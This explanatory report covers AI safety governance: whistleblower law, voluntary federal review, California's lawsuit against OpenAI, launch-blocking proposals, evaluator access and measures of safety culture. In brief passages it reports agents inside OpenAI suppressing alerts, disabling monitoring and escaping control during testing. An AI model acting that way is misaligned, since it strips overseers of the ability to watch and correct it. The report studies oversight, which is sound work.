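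SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but the Assembly's analysis notes that lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections. SB 53 protects reports to managers and public authorities but not to the press, so it does not provide the protection that the 2024 open letter requested for people who go public as a last resort. In Europe, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter thought existing protections left gaps and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office.

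Whistleblower laws can help employees get a warning to people outside the company, but someone outside still needs the power and time to act on it. If an engineer writes to California's attorney general three days before a launch, SB 53 gives the attorney general no way to delay the release while investigating.

### The federal position in late 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies can refuse, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

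The administration finished a framework for these reviews in August. Axios reported that when the administration briefed some companies, they still did not know how long a review would take or who would examine the models. The framework referred to state-of-the-art models and sufficient national risk without defining either. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. These gaps make it hard for a company to plan for a review, and employees cannot tell whether their managers are complying.

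Even so, the government has affected launch dates without formal power, as when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with a government that is also a customer and a regulator, so a request can work like an order. But informal requests follow no published standard, so officials could make them for political reasons, or fail to make them when a model is dangerous.

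The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models. The agency is using its general consumer protection power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can examine whether a company misled its customers, which is a different question from whether a model was safe enough to launch.

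### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to a community's shared rights. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety.

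OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. If a court counted every misled customer as a violation, the penalties for 20,000 customers would total $100 million. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices. A court order could matter more than these payments, because a judge could forbid OpenAI from running certain tests until it had adequate safeguards, which would amount to a compulsory pause. But the case began four months after the break-in and may take years to finish.

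According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested this claim, and OpenAI may have had reasons for the difference, such as a narrower definition of an incident. If the figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had chosen to publish.

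The suit may also make companies less candid. Bonta cites OpenAI's announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is too risky. Aviation regulators have long faced the same problem, and often protect people who report mistakes voluntarily. AI law could similarly reduce penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly and keep the heaviest ones for concealment.

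### When an outside body decides

Until 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the period each time, while the company pressed her to approve the drug. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Congress then changed the law to require FDA approval before a company can sell a new drug.

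The voluntary review of AI models is weaker than even the old drug law. After the 30 days, a company may launch, and officials have no legal power to object.

When a regulator must approve a product before it can be sold, a safety officer no longer has to convince the head of product that waiting is worthwhile. The product team has a reason to pay for good tests, since a poor application could delay the launch by months. Legal requirements had a similar effect in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. Nobody at the company has to take the blame for the delay. A rival with an equally dangerous model has to wait too, which would resolve a prisoner's dilemma between the two companies.

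Regulation also has drawbacks. Patients can die while they wait for a good drug to be approved, and a slow AI regulator could hold back a model that finds cures or repairs security flaws. A regulator also needs staff who understand the product. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and pay them well above normal government salaries. Deadlines can also distort a regulator's decisions, if Carpenter and colleagues are right about the FDA.

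Drug trials are also a better basis for approval than AI tests, because a trial can measure how often a drug harms patients, while no test of an AI model directly measures the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator would face much the same uncertainty as the company, but it would have no financial interest in the launch.

Aviation regulators can also stop a product already in use. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing could not override the decision. But the FAA had approved the aircraft, and grounded it only after regulators in China and Europe had done so. Regulators need to know about a product's faults to make good use of their power to stop it.

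### Proposals to block launches and training

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws "are not enough", although they had seemed the most that was possible. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the launch of a model that fails its tests. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a launch.

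Under Anthropic's plan, testing would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that the government be able to "block or deter" launches that carry a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding overly broad powers. The difference between blocking and deterring matters because a company can decide to pay a fine and launch anyway.

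On 30 November Amodei went further, proposing mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, ABC News reported. He also wanted to block the training, as well as the launch, of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A rule on training would cover dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, as in the Hugging Face break-in. It would be harder to enforce than a rule on launches, because officials can see a launch but need access to a company's computers to know what it is training.

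Anthropic would have to obey these rules, which makes its support for them more credible. But a large company can more easily afford to comply with regulation than a small one, so lawmakers have reason to get advice from people who don't work for AI developers. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help to set the thresholds as well as check them, because food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, companies still set their own thresholds.

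### Do companies control what reviewers see?

Outside reviewers can assess only the evidence they get. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had far more legal power than any reviewer of AI models has now, and it still approved the aircraft without understanding that software.

An AI company can make an outside review misleading without lying, by offering an earlier version of the model, allowing only a week for testing, or choosing a friendly evaluator. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to report how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require the developer to give them any particular access.

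The EU Code has more specific protections, including a rule that companies must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. This prevents them from selecting only good ones, but five examples will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, five random examples have about a 5% chance of including at least one such answer (1 − 0.99⁵), while 300 have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more examples, so the protection depends on whether its staff have time to read them.

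Companies that sign the Code also agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A company could still launch within that time, before the public hears about a problem.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's plan for a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose the most lenient one. The evaluators would have no financial ties to the company. Embedded evaluators partly solve the problem of access, because they can look for evidence that nobody thought to give them. But they may come to like the people they work with, or hope for a job there, so a fixed term and a duty to report to someone outside the company would help.

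With these measures, a reviewer still would not learn everything, but a company would need more of its staff to cooperate in hiding a bad result. Whistleblower protection makes that cooperation harder to get, and reviewers should be able to talk to safety staff without a manager in the room.

### Would legal duties lead to box-ticking?

A company can comply with a law about safety frameworks by producing a document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, based mainly on the EU Code but also on SB 53, with gaps for companies to fill in. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt it and appear well organised without changing how its engineers work.

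Compliance reviews have the same limit. An auditor can correctly find that a company followed its framework even when the framework is weak. The more a company fears a negative finding, the more reason it has to write a framework with rules it cannot break.

Fixed rules are still useful for things that are easy to check, such as whether the tests were complete, whether the required safeguard was running, and whether the person with authority to stop the launch saw the results beforehand. NASA's launch team has set rules for lightning, so it does not have to debate the danger before each launch. METR's template has companies run quick tests each time the effective computing used in training doubles and before they give a model new tools. An outsider can easily check whether a company ran these tests, and a manager in a hurry would struggle to justify skipping them.

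A checklist is poorly suited to judging whether a new kind of danger is acceptable. For these judgments, the law can require the company to give its reasons to a regulator who can reject them. If the regulator can only file the report, the people who write it will probably learn to produce whatever gets filed without questions. If the regulator sometimes sends a report back and delays the launch until the answers improve, they have a reason to think harder about the next one.

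## Can a safety culture be measured and deliberately built?

A regulator can check whether a company ran the tests it promised more easily than whether its managers would heed a bad result a week before a launch. Researchers have mostly studied safety culture indirectly, by surveying workers about the safety climate at their workplace and counting injuries.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined dozens of results from such studies. In the 11 that surveyed groups of workers first and counted injuries afterwards, the correlation between a better climate and injuries was −0.24, where 0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect one. If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, about 58% of groups with a better-than-average climate would have fewer injuries than the typical group, compared with 50% if there were no link. A survey therefore predicts injuries better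 than guessing does, but it is a poor way to judge a single team.

The link also varied between workplaces, and the researchers could not rule out that it was absent or reversed in some. It was weaker when they counted injuries over a longer period, so a company that surveys its staff every two years may be relying on outdated answers.

Some questions predicted injuries better than others. Workers' opinions of their managers' commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and this was the only topic for which the link clearly held across workplaces. Opinions of safety procedures did not reliably predict fewer injuries, although only four studies asked about them. This fits the IAEA group's view that written rules are not enough.

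A 2009 meta-analysis found that injuries correlated more strongly with a group's shared view of its safety climate (−0.39) than with one person's view (−0.14). Group climate also correlated more strongly with voluntary safety behaviour (0.59) than with following compulsory rules (0.40), though this second difference could be due to chance. Raising an unwelcome concern before a launch is closer to voluntary behaviour than to following compulsory rules.

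### Accidents also change the answers

The 2009 analysis did not separate surveys taken before the injuries from those taken after. The order matters because an accident changes what people think of their employer. A worker who saw a colleague get hurt last month may say that managers neglect safety, even if she thought otherwise before. Researchers who survey her after the accident may conclude that a poor safety climate caused it.

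Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.29 between safety climate and injuries in the ten group-level studies that counted injuries first, slightly stronger than the −0.24 in studies that surveyed climate first. A 2006 meta-analysis they cite had found the opposite pattern, with −0.22 when injuries were counted first and −0.33 when the survey came first. Climate and accidents probably affect each other, and nobody has established which effect is larger. Something else, such as old machinery, could also cause both injuries and complaints. Many surveys make this problem worse by asking how dangerous the job is, which depends on the work as well as on the managers.

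Injury counts are unreliable too. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear being disciplined or losing a reward. A factory that recorded only 10 of its 30 injuries would appear safer than one that had 15 and recorded them all.

An AI company would have even more trouble checking its surveys against accidents, because serious accidents are rare. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in August 2026, the answers would have reflected the Hugging Face break-in as well as any lasting habits. A survey before an incident would be more useful, especially if it asked whether managers would delay a launch after a failed test. The company could later compare the answers with what its managers did.

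### What has changed behaviour at work

Outside pressure can make workplaces safer. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (2026) combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in workplaces that inspectors had visited. The plausible range for the average reduction was 3% to 43%, and the reduction was 11% in the two newest studies. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect at any one workplace. Injuries may also have fallen because employers repaired machines, without anyone changing their habits.

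The evidence on leaders' behaviour is less direct. In Park's experiment, students read a story, and the manager's reaction to bad news had a large effect on whether they thought it worth speaking up. The injury studies found a correlation between managers' commitment and injuries in factories. Both suggest starting with managers, but they cannot show how much a course for managers would achieve.

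Training whole teams looks more promising. According to Kroll and colleagues, some forms can substantially improve safety when they help people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles and share an understanding of the system they run. Experiments that assigned a devil's advocate to argue against the group found little effect when the dissent was insincere or the others regarded it as a formality. A company that appoints someone to oppose every launch should therefore choose a person with real doubts and let those doubts affect the decision.

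Kroll and colleagues also describe the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. The exercise lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal, and it takes little effort to try before a launch.

Rewards can backfire, as the unreported injuries suggest. A bonus for a month without accidents gives workers a reason to hide accidents as well as prevent them, and hiding an accident is often easier than preventing one.

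### Microsoft's bonus for security

In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major hacks, concluded that "Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Tom Warren reported in The Verge that Microsoft then tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals.

Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* shows that security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so the security part was worth $750,000 at target and at most $1.5 million. The independent directors scored his work on security at 140%, so he received $1.05 million for it.

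Nadella's target stock award for the year was $50 million. It depended on growth in revenue from cloud services, consumer products and games, and on how Microsoft's shares performed against other companies', but not on security. At target, security accounted for about 1.25% of his $60 million in salary, bonus and stock. If a delay for security reasons had reduced the stock award by 3%, he would have lost $1.5 million, as much as he could have earned from a perfect security score.

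The directors justified the score by citing the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, and progress in areas such as protecting engineering systems and responding to threats. This is evidence of effort, but it comes from the people who awarded the bonus. They did not report how often attackers succeeded before and after the pay change. Even that figure would not isolate the effect of the bonus, because Microsoft began its security programme in November 2023, before it changed executives' pay.

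The bonus may still have been useful as a signal, since employees notice what their chief executive has to answer for. But removing the penalty for delays would do more to make them easier to accept. If a breach of a published threshold delayed a launch, the company could lower an executive's revenue target by the amount the launch would have earned, so that the executive would neither gain nor lose by waiting.

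### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues object to treating culture as a tool. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warned that engineers tend to think of culture as like an operating system that an organisation can install. Kroll and colleagues see it as a set of norms, meanings and practices that grows out of an organisation's history and the distribution of power within it. It affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but does not itself produce those actions.

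A junior pilot may work in a culture that allows her to overrule a captain when safety demands it, but whether her decision stands depends on whether the airline has already accepted the short-term loss that may follow. The same applies to an engineer who objects to a launch. Kroll and colleagues argue that allowing people to raise concerns is not enough, and that the organisation must also agree beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive, "rather than relitigating the issue each time".

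If they are right, a company that copies the visible practices of safe organisations may gain very little. Checklists and documentation can become rituals, and drills and premortems can even do harm if they lead people to believe that safety is taken care of. Silicon Valley Bank had the right component in its risk department, which ran a stress test and correctly found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. People there did not want that answer, so the department changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

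They add that outside pressure can overwhelm even good practices. Where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, they think regulation or some other outside force has to constrain the company.

The opposing view is that structures and incentives shape habits over time. People who repeatedly see launches delayed after a breach, and see nobody suffer for it, will start to expect this. Planners will leave time for delays, and new employees will learn that this is how things work. In the accounting study, workplace misconduct became less common at American companies after they cut back on stock options, even though they had not made the cuts to improve their culture.

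Kroll and colleagues themselves supply some of the best evidence for this view. They credit site reliability engineering, which uses error budgets, with helping to create a culture in which delaying a launch after a threshold is breached "becomes acceptable despite the associated costs". In their account, it worked because its supporters persuaded senior managers to commit in advance to a long-term reputation for reliability. The error budget moved the argument over launches to an earlier stage and made overrides harder, but it did not remove the politics, as Google's engineers have claimed it did.

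The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. A company cannot directly create the habit of accepting delays, but it can set a risk limit, decide who applies it and attach serious consequences to overriding those people, and the habit may follow. NASA's experience after Challenger suggests the habit may not last, because these arrangements probably shape habits only while they have funding and authority.

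A company can test whether a structure is changing habits. If it is, the second and third delays should cause less argument than the first, and fewer people should ask for an override. If every breach still causes the same argument after two or three years, the company has adopted a procedure without building a safety culture.

### What outside ratings measure

Outsiders usually have to judge AI companies by what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Seven experts read public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers from the five companies that responded. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

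Very little of the grade concerns culture. One of the four governance indicators covers whether employees feel able to report problems and what happened to those who did. If a reviewer weighted the four equally, it would make up a quarter of one of the six areas, or about 4% of the overall grade. The institute acknowledges that its approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also cannot verify what companies tell it.

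Companies' conduct often differed from their policies where reviewers could compare the two. The reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company was enforcing an agreement that forbade someone to criticise it. The previous edition reached a similar conclusion, as the title of Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) indicates.

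Published policies can also change after a company has received credit for them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−, although one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined such frameworks everywhere. Both judgements can be fair, because a detailed policy may be the best available and still not require a delay.

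The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out most of that year's pauses and delays, including OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. Its grades help show what companies have promised and disclosed, and put some pressure on them to publish more.

Some ratings test the products instead. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents, and open-weight models did worst. Testing products avoids relying on policies, but a well-behaved model may come from a company that has never had to choose between safety and a launch date.

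### Counting breaches as well as delays

A count of publicised delays can mislead because it omits the breaches after which a company launched anyway. Suppose company A has 30 breaches in a year, announces delays after six and launches anyway after the other 24, while company B has two breaches and announces a delay both times. A would look more careful by number of delays, even though it delayed after only 20% of its breaches and B after 100%.

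B's perfect score is weak evidence, though, because a company that delayed after only 22% of breaches would still have about a 5% chance of delaying both times (0.22²). Counting breaches in internal use as well would give better evidence. If B had also had ten of those and stopped work after each, a company with a 78% rate would have only about a 5% chance of matching its twelve stops out of twelve (0.78¹²). The published figures should list internal breaches separately, since a company gives up less by stopping an experiment than by delaying a product.

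A could also improve its figure without delaying any launches. If it reclassified 20 of its 24 launches as involving no breach, its record would show delays after six of ten breaches, or 60%. Someone outside the product teams therefore has to keep the count and include every case in which nobody could show that the model was within the limit.

Three other records would help to explain the percentage:

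| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breaches followed by a delay | Every breach, the threshold in force at the time, and whether the launch waited | The company tests less, or redefines a breach |
| Overrides and their reasons | Who overruled whom, why, and whether the reason later proved correct | Staff drop objections that they expect to lose |
| Time from first concern to decision | The date an employee first raised the problem, the date someone with authority decided, and the planned launch date | A quick decision may be a quick dismissal |
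| What happened to those who raised it | Pay, promotion, new assignments and departures over the next two years, compared with similar colleagues | Numbers are small, and people leave for many reasons |

Response time should be measured from the first concern rather than from a formal finding. For example, OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of its finding, but an outsider cannot tell whether an employee had raised the problem weeks earlier.

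The last measure is the hardest to interpret. If eight people at a company held up launches and four of them left within two years, compared with 20% of similar colleagues, the difference looks bad. But even if the eight were no more likely to leave than anyone else, there would be about a 6% chance of losing at least four of them. An auditor would have to interview them, and probably keep their names from its managers.

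Executives' bonuses should not depend directly on any of these figures. A manager who earned more for a high share of delays would have a reason to record fewer breaches, just as staff at a factory that pays a bonus for few accidents have a reason to record fewer injuries. It would be safer to give the figures to the board and an outside auditor, along with enough of the underlying records to check them.
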